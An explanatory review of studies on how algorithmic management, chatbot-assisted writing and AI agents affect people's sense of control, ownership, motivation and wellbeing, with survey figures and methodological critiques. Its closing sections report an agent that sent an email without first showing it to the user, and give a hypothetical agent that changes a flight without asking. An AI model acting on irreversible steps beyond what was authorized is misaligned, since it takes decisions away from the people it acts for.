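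None of these interviews isolates the effect of letting the device adjust itself. Researchers could test this by switching the same patients between fixed and self-adjusting stimulation without telling them which was on, and asking each time how much they felt like themselves. Any difference would then be due to the type of stimulation rather than to the surgery, the illness or the idea of having a machine in the brain.

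## What happens to workers whose manager is an algorithm?

Clinicians who use AI can usually reject what it proposes. Workers under algorithmic management often have less say, because the software does their manager's job rather than theirs. Their employer chooses to delegate these decisions to the software, which may assign their tasks, set their shifts, track their speed, calculate their pay or dismiss them.

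Workers managed by algorithms tend to report less autonomy, more stress and worse health. But most studies surveyed them only once, and the same software often speeds up the work or makes it less secure. This makes it hard to tell how much of the harm comes from losing control.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites a 2024 survey in which it affected 42.3% of EU workers, with shares ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. Another 2024 survey estimated that only 14.5% of firms used it. Most systems assist human managers rather than replace them.

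### Six functions in one warehouse job

Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2021), in *Algorithms as work designers*, identify six management functions that software can perform. Each can reduce a different part of a worker's job control:

| Function | What the software does | What the worker may have less say over |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Sets shifts or nudges people to work at certain times | When to work |
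| Goal setting | Assigns tasks and sets targets | Which task to do next, and how fast |
| Monitoring | Records location, movements or speed | How to do the task |
| Performance management | Rates workers and gives automatic feedback | Which parts of the job to put first |
| Pay | Calculates pay and bonuses from the recorded data | How long to work, and at what, to earn enough |
| Dismissal | Recommends dismissals or carries them out | Whether to risk refusing an instruction |

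A woman who collects orders in a warehouse might learn from her phone on Sunday evening that she starts at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, because the software predicts a busy morning. She might once have swapped the early shift with a colleague, but the software doesn't allow swaps. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker describe the same problem in healthcare, where automated scheduling can stop colleagues from making friendly arrangements. In some shops and restaurants, people with low performance scores get worse shifts or few guaranteed hours.

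A warehouse worker might carry a handheld scanner that shows her which item to fetch and how long she has, with no way to rearrange the list to save herself some walking. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, describes a similar arrangement, in which metrics set the pace and the worker's handheld device supplies the data to check it. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker cite a hotel where software sent housekeepers to rooms according to when guests arrived. The housekeepers could no longer plan their day, and their work became more tiring because they had to zigzag between floors with heavy equipment.

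The scanner also records how fast she works. She is allowed to stop and help a new colleague, but the scanner registers only a gap between items, which makes her recorded pace slower. People in this position may start "working for data," concentrating on whatever the system measures and neglecting the rest.

During her break, a worker sees on a screen that she ranks 14th out of 40. This feedback has some value because she knows exactly what the company expects of her. But rankings can make colleagues compete instead of supporting each other. If the company keeps raising the target to match its fastest workers, everyone has to work harder to keep meeting it.

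A worker whose bonus depends on her rank loses money if she slows down to pack fragile goods carefully. Workers on gig platforms can have even less say over their pay, and some have protested about sudden, unexplained drops.

On Friday, the software warns her that she is below target and could lose her job. Fully automatic dismissal occurs mainly on gig platforms, which may deactivate a worker's account after poor ratings. The software's threat doesn't directly change what she does or how she does it, but it makes her less willing to refuse an instruction. It also makes her job less secure, which could distress her even if she had complete control over her work.

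She still has some influence. If she works faster, her rank and bonus improve, and perhaps her next shifts do too. But she has little job control, because she can't decide what to do, how to do it or when.

### How much worse off are these workers?

Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024), in *Computer in Command*, surveyed union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, mostly in warehouses and customer service. Of these, 5,141 completed the questionnaire. The researchers scored each person's exposure to algorithmic management from 0 (certain that their workplace used none of the forms in the survey) to 1 (certain that it used them all). They then estimated how typical workers at each extreme would answer other questions, after adjusting for age, pay, education, sector and other factors:

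| Measure, from 0 to 1 | No algorithmic management | Most algorithmic management |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Trust between staff and management | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Job satisfaction and motivation | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Workers with more exposure also reported more stress, heavier workloads and greater fear of losing their jobs. But few people were at the extremes. The average exposure score was 0.38, which corresponds to a drop in autonomy of about 0.08, compared with 0.21 at the maximum score.

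Jensen and colleagues also asked workers whether the software reduced their freedom to decide how to work. Among those exposed to at least one form of the software, 34% agreed and 34% disagreed. Among those exposed to five or more, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Only 15.3% of the people who received the survey responded, so workers with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest dataset, telephone interviews with about 27,000 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland in spring 2022. It counts how many of three functions each person's workplace used: monitoring, automatic allocation of tasks or hours, and performance ratings. Each additional function was associated with 6% higher odds of fatigue and of stress, depression or anxiety; 7% higher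 odds of accidents; 8% higher odds of muscle or joint problems; and 11% higher odds of headaches or eyestrain.

These differences are small for any one worker. If someone has a 28% chance of reporting stress, depression or anxiety with none of the functions, the estimate implies a chance of about 29% with one and 32% with all three. The increases could still add up to many cases, since more than half of the workers reported at least one function.

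An earlier analysis of the same survey for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, produced larger figures. Among 27,250 workers, each extra unit of intensity was associated with 21% more psychosocial risks (such as time pressure) and 16.5% more health problems. The gap may exist because Müller and colleagues adjusted for time pressure, bullying, lack of autonomy and other sources of stress. This adjustment would understate the harm if the software causes some of this stress, but omitting it would exaggerate the harm if the stress has other causes.

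A smaller study found much stronger links. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers. Severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among those with high exposure to algorithmic management as among those with little or none (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.02). Accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common, and frequent muscle or joint pain was 1.54 times as common. Among warehouse workers alone, only the links with distress and accidents were clear.

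Only 84 people in the Swedish study had high exposure. The researchers recruited mainly through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which may have attracted people with complaints about their employer's software. The true differences could therefore be smaller than the study found.

PEROSH, a network of European workplace safety institutes, reviewed 33 journal articles and 6 reports from 2022 to 2024 in *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (2025). The review concludes that algorithmic management tends to increase workloads and time pressure while reducing workers' control and their contact with other people. Vignola and colleagues' earlier review of 45 studies raised similar concerns about higher demands and less autonomy.

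The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The PEROSH review includes both the Nordic survey and the EU-OSHA analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Many of the other studies are interviews or case studies, which can show how software affects people but not how often.

### Does the software cause the harm?

Employers may introduce algorithmic management in response to conditions that are themselves stressful. A delivery company, for example, may start tracking its drivers because it has tight deadlines, which would be stressful even without the tracking. Jensen and colleagues adjusted for sector, pay and workplace size, but two warehouses of the same size can have very different deadlines and managers.

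Unhappiness could also affect what workers report about the software. In the Nordic survey, 46% of respondents were unsure whether a computer assigned their tasks, and 40% were unsure whether one set their hours. Someone who already distrusts their employer may be quicker to suspect that a computer is watching them. This is a less likely explanation for the link with accidents, since unhappiness is unlikely to make people report sick leave they never took.

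Surveying people more than once can reduce some of these problems. KeAi, an academic publisher, describes a study of 242 food delivery riders in China, surveyed in two stages a month apart, which found that algorithmic control had both positive and negative consequences. The month between surveys makes it less likely that one bad day affected all of a rider's answers, but the study can't show how the same riders would have felt without the algorithm.

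Stronger evidence would come from following workers before and after their employer introduces the software, and comparing them with similar workers whose employer introduces it later. The newest studies, including Müller and colleagues' analysis, still rely on surveys that each worker answered only once.

Experiments have tested the narrower question of whether people react differently to instructions from software than to instructions from a human. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes two sets of such experiments. In one, people doing paid online tasks showed no significant difference in motivation, performance or sense of fairness between an AI manager and a human one. In the other, a series of five studies that included live instructions from a chatbot manager, people felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions under algorithmic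 management.

Taking orders from a machine can hurt people's pride, but it doesn't always. These experiments kept the job roughly the same and changed only the manager. They did not test the effects of months of constant monitoring, rising targets or unpredictable shifts. If the harm reported in the surveys is real, it may come more from how employers use the software than from taking orders from a machine.

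### Lost control, heavier workloads or insecurity?

Researchers often use mediation analysis to work out why two things go together. It splits the overall link between algorithmic management and strain into a part that runs through another factor, such as autonomy, and a part that doesn't:

total link = direct link + (a × b)

Here, a is the change in autonomy that goes with one more unit of algorithmic management, and b is the change in strain that goes with one more unit of autonomy among workers with the same amount of algorithmic management. If a is −0.5 and b is −0.4, the path through autonomy is their product, 0.2. The direct link includes every route the researchers did not measure.

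Röttgen et al. (2025) surveyed 297 German workers in warehouses, delivery services and online task work. They measured how much of the job was controlled by software, how fast people had to work, how many decisions they could make, and how irritated they were, which can include dwelling on work problems at home. More algorithmic management was associated with a faster pace (a standardized association of 0.35) and, less strongly, with lower autonomy (−0.15).

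Neither work pace nor autonomy seems to explain much of the irritation. The published correlations allow a rough mediation calculation, without the study's adjustments for age, gender and type of job. The correlation between algorithmic management and irritation was 0.24. Work pace accounts for about 0.02 of this and autonomy for less than 0.01, which leaves 0.21 unexplained. Imprecise questions about pace and autonomy could make both look less important than they are.

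Surveillance may account for some of the rest. Of the four functions that Röttgen et al. measured, monitoring had the strongest correlation with irritation (0.33). When Müller and colleagues considered the three functions in the European data together, only monitoring was linked to all five types of health problem. People may find being watched stressful even if they can work however they like.

A Chinese study gives autonomy a much larger role. Ma, Chen and Jing (2026), in *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, surveyed 338 full-time employees whose work was at least moderately under algorithmic control. More algorithmic management went with lower wellbeing, and the total link of −0.53 divides as follows:

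| Path from algorithmic management to wellbeing | Size |
|---|---|
| Through frustrated autonomy | −0.15 |
| Through fear of being replaced by AI | −0.09 |
| Through frustrated autonomy, then fear of replacement | −0.05 |
| Direct | −0.24 |

The paths that include frustrated autonomy make up almost 40% of the total. But one of the four questions used to measure algorithmic management was whether it restricted people's decisions, so some link with frustrated autonomy was almost inevitable. Ma and colleagues also did not measure workload or pay. If fast-paced jobs are also restrictive, harm from the pace could appear to come from lost autonomy.

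Ma and colleagues' analysis also can't establish whether frustrated autonomy makes people afraid of replacement or the fear comes first. They preferred the autonomy-first order on theoretical grounds, but a model with the reverse order fit the data exactly as well.

The German and Chinese studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Röttgen et al. asked how many decisions people could make, which is close to job control. Ma and colleagues asked whether people felt forced to do things at work. Workers can have little freedom and not mind, but those who say they feel forced are already reporting that they mind. The Chinese result therefore fits self-determination theory, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when an employer takes decisions away.

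Mediation analysis can test whether the data are consistent with a proposed explanation, but it can't prove the explanation, because people with more autonomy may differ in other ways from people with less. To isolate the effect of control, an employer could let a random half of its warehouse workers choose the order in which they fetch items, while keeping everyone's targets, monitoring and pay the same.

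In the Nordic survey, algorithmic management was not associated with lower autonomy, trust or job satisfaction in workplaces where employees had a lot of influence over company decisions. It was still associated with more stress, heavier workloads and greater job insecurity there. This suggests that lost autonomy isn't the only source of the stress, though workplaces that consult their employees may differ in other ways too.

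On gig platforms, the effects of insecure pay are especially hard to separate from those of lost control. Platform workers often lack the benefits of ordinary employment and earn nothing between tasks, according to research reported by Medical Xpress (2023). A courier waiting for an order may feel powerless over the app and worry about the rent. The courier would have the same worry about money if a human dispatcher offered the same terms.

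However, insecure contracts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. About 91% of the Swedish logistics workers had permanent jobs. When Nilsson and colleagues adjusted for income, contract type, hours and other background factors, the ratio for psychological distress fell from 2.75 to 2.12 but remained high. They did not adjust for workload or autonomy, so they couldn't tell which of these matters more.

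Losing job control probably makes some workers less satisfied and less trusting. The pace of work and constant monitoring, which often come with the same software, are at least as plausible as loss of control as causes of stress and physical health problems.

### When workers prefer the software

Some workers see advantages in algorithmic management. Couriers in China have mentioned flexible hours, transparent pay and avoiding office politics. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* cites research in which monitoring made women in gig work feel safer. In the Nordic survey, 54% of workers whose speed or performance was assessed by a computer thought the results led to at least one kind of benefit, such as a bonus or promotion, and 48% thought they led to penalties such as warnings or worse shifts.

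Couriers who can log off at any time may have less control over their hours than it seems. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker describe platforms that use workers' acceptance rates to decide which jobs to offer them next, so a courier who refuses an order could be offered fewer later. Some platforms also encourage people to work at particular times, and those who ignore the prompts may earn much less.

Software can also make work easier by removing obstacles. Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* that algorithmic management may reduce some of the uncertainty in a job, even as it reduces autonomy. A new warehouse worker might be glad the scanner shows where everything is. But Röttgen and colleagues also expect algorithmic management to make future work harder to predict, for example when a system keeps changing people's tasks. Clear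 rules help only if workers know them and the company doesn't keep changing them.

Another possible advantage is fairness. Jensen and colleagues cite an argument that algorithms could reduce bias in management decisions, although the customer ratings that some systems use may be unreliable. Suppose a supervisor always gives the best shifts to friends and ignores what other workers ask for. If software replaces the supervisor and grants requests in the order they arrive, one of those other workers can get a better shift by asking early, so she has more control over her hours than she did under a human manager.

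## What happens to people who hand writing and thinking tasks to AI?

Office workers who use a chatbot usually have more control than warehouse workers under algorithmic management. Many decide when to use it, and they can rewrite its output. Even so, experiments suggest that people who let AI write for them feel that the result is less their own, and some become less confident or less motivated. Surveys of people who use AI at work are more reassuring, but many of those people chose how much to use it.

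### Pasting, collaborating and writing without AI

The effect seems to depend heavily on how people use AI. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues tested this in an experiment described in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management completed two writing tasks similar to their daily work. For the first task, the researchers assigned each person to write without AI, to develop their own ideas with AI, or to copy and paste an AI-generated response. Everyone did the second task without AI.

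After the first task, the people who pasted felt nearly 20% less ownership of their text than those who wrote without AI. Their other ratings, compared with the same group, were:

| Rating | After the first task | After the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaning of the work | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment of the task | Higher | Fell sharply |
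| Satisfaction with the result | Higher | 21% lower |

The gains in enjoyment and satisfaction after the first task reached 29%. People who collaborated with AI rated their ownership, self-efficacy and meaning about the same as those who wrote without it. When the collaborators returned to unaided work, their satisfaction fell less than that of people who had pasted AI text.

An employer who surveyed only the people who pasted, only after the first task, and asked just about enjoyment and satisfaction would have seen pasting as an improvement. Asking about confidence and meaning would have revealed some of the harm immediately, but the fall in satisfaction appeared only when people had to write for themselves again. How much that fall matters depends on the job. People who always have AI available may rarely experience it, but someone who drafts reports with AI and has to answer questions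 in meetings without it could experience it every day.

The lower sense of ownership was probably accurate, since people who paste a response have little influence over its wording. The drop in self-efficacy is more surprising, because the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short for people to lose their writing skills. Yin suggests that people felt less needed after seeing AI do the task well. They may also have compared their own second text with the polished one they had just pasted.

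Yin also expects passive use to make people enjoy their jobs less in the long term, but an experiment this short can't show that. The losses in confidence and meaning lasted into the next task but might disappear after a few more. The researchers also told people to paste, and someone who chooses to paste a routine email may not feel a loss of meaning.

### Regaining control without regaining interest

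Earlier experiments found that people can regain their sense of control and still be less interested in the work. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports on four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues with about 3,500 participants. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone, while others did both alone. Among those who switched from ChatGPT to working alone, intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%.

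They also felt more in control once they worked alone, according to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025). ChatGPT improved their first piece of work but did not make them better at the second, and in some cases they did slightly worse on the second than people who had never used it.

The researchers think motivation falls because people who are not fully in charge of a task feel disconnected from it. That could explain boredom while using ChatGPT, but it does not easily explain why people were bored after regaining control. A simpler explanation is contrast. Writing a performance review from scratch may feel tedious to someone who has just written an email with ChatGPT's help, even if they would otherwise have found it interesting.

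The two sets of experiments also differ on whether collaboration protects people. Wu and colleagues describe their participants as collaborating with AI, yet the participants' motivation fell. In Lee and Yin's experiment, collaboration seemed to prevent most of the harm. The two teams measured different feelings, and "collaboration" can mean anything from asking for a few ideas to lightly editing a finished draft.

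### How ownership falls as AI does more

*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the AI's share of the work more precisely. In it, 162 Chinese students had 20 minutes to create a 30-second piece of music on a cyberpunk theme. At the low level of automation, AI suggested chords or short continuations, and the students wrote the melody and structure. At the medium level, it generated short phrases for them to rework. At the high level, it generated the whole piece, and students could make at most one small change.

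Half the students had at least six years of formal musical training, and the other half had two years or less. Their average ratings, out of 7, were:

| Automation | Ownership, little training | Ownership, trained | Sense of agency, little training | Sense of agency, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 5.23 | 4.96 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 4.57 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| High | 4.03 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.45 |

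Students' actual influence over the music fell at each step, so their lower ratings were reasonable. Trained musicians' sense of agency fell by 1.73 points from low to high automation, compared with 1.04 for the others. This resembles the radiation oncologists' fear of becoming button-pushers, since both groups had spent years learning to do what the machine took over.

He argues that automation weakens ownership partly because people put in less effort. Students who found the task less demanding felt less ownership, but they answered all the questions together after finishing, so the data can't show which feeling came first. The effort explanation is still plausible, because young professionals in *If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (2024) said that having to rework ChatGPT's output gave them a sense of ownership and control.

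Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, studied 408 people and found that using AI for a task reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, though less among those highly satisfied with their jobs. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compared ordinary AI writing help with a version that drew on writers' own highlights. Writers with the personalized version relied on AI more and felt less ownership (an average of 3.72, compared with 4.80), but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. An employer who asked only about satisfaction could miss the loss of ownership.

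### Goals written by AI

Ownership may matter more when people have to act on what the AI has written. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write about their past year, then randomly divided them into two groups. One group wrote three personal goals, and the other had to retype, word for word, three goals that an AI model had written from their reflections.

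The AI's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5 on the usual checklist of whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people who received the AI's goals reported less ownership (4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22) and less commitment (4.53, compared with 6.05). They also felt less capable of achieving their goals, although they rated them as less difficult.

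Two weeks later, 332 people answered a second survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The gap in ownership had narrowed only slightly. This is some of the best evidence that handing a thinking task to AI can affect what people do later, although it relies on participants' own reports.

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ownership rather than to the quality of the goals. But the checklist does not measure whether a person wants the goal. People who wrote their own goals could choose anything, while the AI had to guess what people wanted from an account of their previous year. A goal such as "Run three times a week until June" is specific and measurable, but it is no use to someone who hates running. Participants also could not reject or edit the AI's goals, so the experiment resembles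 being assigned goals by someone else. A better test of authorship would have the AI word a goal the person had already chosen.

### Surveys of people who use AI at work

Some surveys link AI use to higher wellbeing. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 360 employees three times, two weeks apart, asking first about AI use, then about how meaningful and engaging their work was, and finally about wellbeing. Reported wellbeing a month later was higher among employees who used AI more often, by about 0.12 points for each extra point of AI use (both on five-point scales). More frequent users also found their work more meaningful and engaging, which accounted for most of the link and is the opposite of what the experiments on passive use would suggest.

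Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as emotional wellbeing, but their questions included whether people found their work interesting and were satisfied with its content, which is closer to job satisfaction than to mood. Although the surveys were done in sequence, they can't show that AI use improved wellbeing, because the researchers did not measure wellbeing at the start. People who already like their jobs may be keener to try new tools, and the researchers measured AI use partly by asking how often people "proactively" turned to it. Everyone in the sample used AI regularly, so the surveys left out people who had tried it, disliked it and stopped.

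The link with meaning and engagement was stronger among people who said AI took a larger part in their decisions and problem-solving. If involving AI in decisions always made work feel less meaningful, the link should have been weaker in this group. These employees may have stayed in charge of the decisions while using AI to think them through.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no systematic link in Finnish national data between how intensively workers used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. The data run from 2018 to 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the AI in the study was probably not the kind that drafts reports.

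Random assignment solves the main problem with these surveys, since enthusiasts can't sort themselves into the group that uses AI. But it also takes away a choice people often have in ordinary jobs, where they may give AI the meeting notes and write the strategy paper themselves. An experiment that tells people to paste an answer, or to adopt goals they did not write, may therefore exaggerate the harm to people who delegate by choice. Its results may apply better to employees whose managers insist that they use AI for everything.

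Experiments that give people more freedom in how they use AI have found milder effects. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT increased job satisfaction, though the increase disappeared after two weeks. *If the Machine Is As Good As Me* reports that the participants' self-efficacy also rose slightly, even though they mainly used ChatGPT in place of their own effort. By contrast, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in early creative work can make people less satisfied.

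The experiments are the better evidence that handing over a whole piece of writing makes people feel less ownership of it, because their existing attitudes can't easily explain the result. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people become unhappier over months of work. Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing* describes a planned 18-month trial with 38,000 office employees in 96 countries, which will measure stress, mental health and job satisfaction, among other things. However, the trial's chatbot coaches people on managing projects, relationships and stress, so the results may tell us little about what happens when AI does their work for them.

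### Are the most enjoyable tasks the most exposed?

Delegation should do less harm if people can hand over the chores and keep the tasks they enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI suits that division of labor. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks they knew well, on questions such as whether a task gave them freedom or made them happy. They then had an AI model, GPT-4o, play the part of workers in different occupations and rate 10,131 tasks.

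The researchers used an index based on patents to compare 3,179 tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up with 2,349 that were less exposed to AI. The more exposed tasks, such as an art director's basic layout designs, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks, such as counseling students, depended more on noticing emotions, meeting in person and building relationships.

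The differences may be small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted gaps as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings differed from those of human workers by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than the workers differed from one another. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a shared bias would not. For example, GPT-4o might rate design work as fun because people often describe it that way.

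The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the human ratings. Six of the seven differences held up, but the one for creativity did not, so the results for happiness and freedom are more convincing than the claim that AI threatens creative work in particular. Many workers care at least as much about helping a student or getting to know a client, so the study does not show that AI threatens everything people value.

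People can also keep doing a task that AI could do. For example, an art director who enjoys layouts can keep sketching them and use AI to resize the images. But Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, technology vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks go to AI before workers have any say.

### Lost control, lost skill and the fear of being replaceable

A person who feels worse after using AI may have lost control over the work, lost the ability to do it alone, or begun to doubt that anyone needs them. Most of the experiments don't separate these possible causes. For example, a professional who pastes in an AI-written memo has little say over the text, gets no practice, and sees a machine do their job.

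Nikolova and colleagues isolated something close to the last of these. They asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers randomly told some people that AI had written them and others that a human professional had. Although nobody lost any control or skill, people who thought the slogans came from AI found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, which about 26% of all participants did, though this effect came mainly from the Dutch participants.

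So just believing that a machine did the creative work can make a person's own contribution seem less worthwhile. The effect on meaning was tiny, but the participants only helped with a campaign for a few minutes and had no jobs at stake. A copywriter who writes slogans for a living might react much more strongly.

AI can raise people's performance without changing what they can do alone. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped less educated people catch up with more educated ones, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. This shows that their improvement with AI did not become skill. Finding out whether anyone's skills got worse would require testing the same people before and after months of AI use.

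People who delegate to AI can become less confident even if their skills don't decline. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a survey of 1,923 people in the United States and Canada, six in ten of whom said that AI "did most of the thinking." Participants reported less confidence in their own reasoning, but people who doubt their reasoning may also rely on AI more. Chi and colleagues found that AI-written goals reduced feelings of ownership most among people who started with little self-confidence, and they suggest these people are also the most likely to want AI's help.

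Getting more help from AI does not always lower students' confidence. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, ran a pilot experiment with Korean undergraduates writing argumentative essays. Confidence in writing rose among students who used AI for ideas and fell among those who used it for sentences. It stayed high among those who used AI throughout, though they showed signs of feeling less ownership of their essays. These results are exploratory.

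Li, Xian and Du (2026), in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, interviewed 50 students at five Chinese universities. Those who let AI supply the main argument or structure said the work felt distant and was hard to remember or explain. Some also worried about the gap between what they had handed in and what they could do alone. This worry may be correct, so it is not necessarily a harm in itself. It led some students to practice without AI and others to hide how much they relied on it. Students who planned first, questioned the AI's suggestions and revised the text in their own voice tended to feel that the work was still theirs.

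## What do people want to keep when an AI agent acts for them?

A person who drafts a letter with a chatbot can read it before sending it, but an AI agent may send the letter itself. In recent studies, people were generally willing to let an agent do many of the steps in a task. But they often wanted to approve actions that are hard to undo, and some wanted to keep doing tasks they find rewarding. Most of these studies measured preferences or trust rather than wellbeing, so they don't show how much losing that control or those tasks would hurt people.

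### Setting a goal, then waiting

When an agent works unattended, the person is mostly involved at the start and the end. The woman who wants a hotel in Lisbon sets a goal and a budget, and the agent may then work for an hour while she does something else. She can check on it, it may ask her a question, or she may hear nothing until it has paid for the room. She can have a lot of influence through her instructions but almost none afterwards. If she forgets to mention that she can't climb stairs, the agent may book a room she can't reach, and she may not find out until she arrives.

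*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) tested a very brief form of delegation. In an online game, 50 people tried to collect points by making a character move left or right. In some rounds they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, the computer said the direction aloud before the character moved.

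People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they chose its direction, and that they had not when they only pressed the space bar. Pressing the key set off the movement in both cases, so their judgments seem to have depended on whether they had decided anything that mattered. This suggests that people can feel responsible for what a machine does if their instructions are specific. But each round took about a second, and pressing an arrow key left the computer nothing to decide, whereas an agent that books a hotel makes many choices the user never specified.

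Didion and colleagues also found intentional binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the movement. They conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome. However, binding is a poor measure of that feeling, and the interval between the voice and the movement did not begin with the person's own action.

### Three complaints about an agent

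People can be unhappy with an agent for very different reasons:

| Complaint | Example | Is it about control? | Would a perfect agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work | The agent books a hotel above a nightclub | No | Yes |
| Overstepping | It books a good hotel, but also changes her flight without asking | Yes | Yes |
| Missing out | It books the ideal hotel, but she had looked forward to choosing one | Yes | No |

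People who complain about an agent's bad work may ask for more control, but only because they want a better result, so a more competent agent would satisfy them. Even a perfect agent, one that does the task as well as possible and never goes beyond what the person has authorized, would not help someone who wanted to do the task themselves. One event, such as an agent rebooking someone on a 4 a.m. flight, can prompt several complaints.

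### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about hypothetical tasks for an AI agent. The 45 tasks covered nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. The researchers separate four aspects of delegation:

- **Execution:** how much of the task the AI carries out
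- **Involvement:** how much the person takes part
- **Leadership:** how much the AI directs the work
- **Authority:** who makes the final decision

For example, a traveler could give up execution but keep authority by letting an agent do all the searching and form-filling while insisting on approving the payment.

People rated how much of a task they wanted an agent to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all the tasks, 15% of answers favored handing over the whole task and 16% favored handing over none of it.

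Trust predicted these preferences much better than worry about missing out did. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. Even people who were extremely worried would delegate only about 0.3 points less than similar people who were not worried at all. These figures are averages over many kinds of task, including chores such as scheduling appointments, and Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether the worry mattered more in some areas of life than in others.

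The survey provides less evidence about involvement and authority. The question on involvement was about how much collaboration a task would need to succeed, so the answers can't show whether people value taking part for its own sake. The evidence on authority comes from written comments. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." Wheeler and colleagues argue that people often favor this kind of limited autonomy, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable comments explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. The other commenters may have taken these for granted or not cared about them.

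The survey measured preferences, not wellbeing. Nobody delegated anything, and people can be wrong about what they would miss.

Preferences about household robots also depend on the task. Yang and colleagues asked participants to rank robots for different tasks. People tended to prefer the autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves for fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies. Participants also felt more in control of a robot they had taught than of one steered by a hired professional.

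People also most often chose to steer the robot when it would play a board game with their sick mother, but their reasons were more social. One participant cared about "which robot best represents me." A perfect safety record might persuade people to let a robot fetch medication, but even if it played the board game flawlessly, the mother would still not be spending time with her child.

Whether people minded a hired operator depended heavily on trust. Some did not want a stranger to see their packages and address, while another compared the operator to a pet sitter. The researchers estimated that someone who trusted the operator would feel about as much in control as with a robot they had taught. Participants were again reacting to descriptions, and their answers measure preferences and imagined control rather than wellbeing.

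### Regret after the agent sends an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied people using a real agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, which can read files, send messages and run commands on a computer, for five everyday tasks. In one of them, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students' average ratings, out of 5, were:

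| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Email a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

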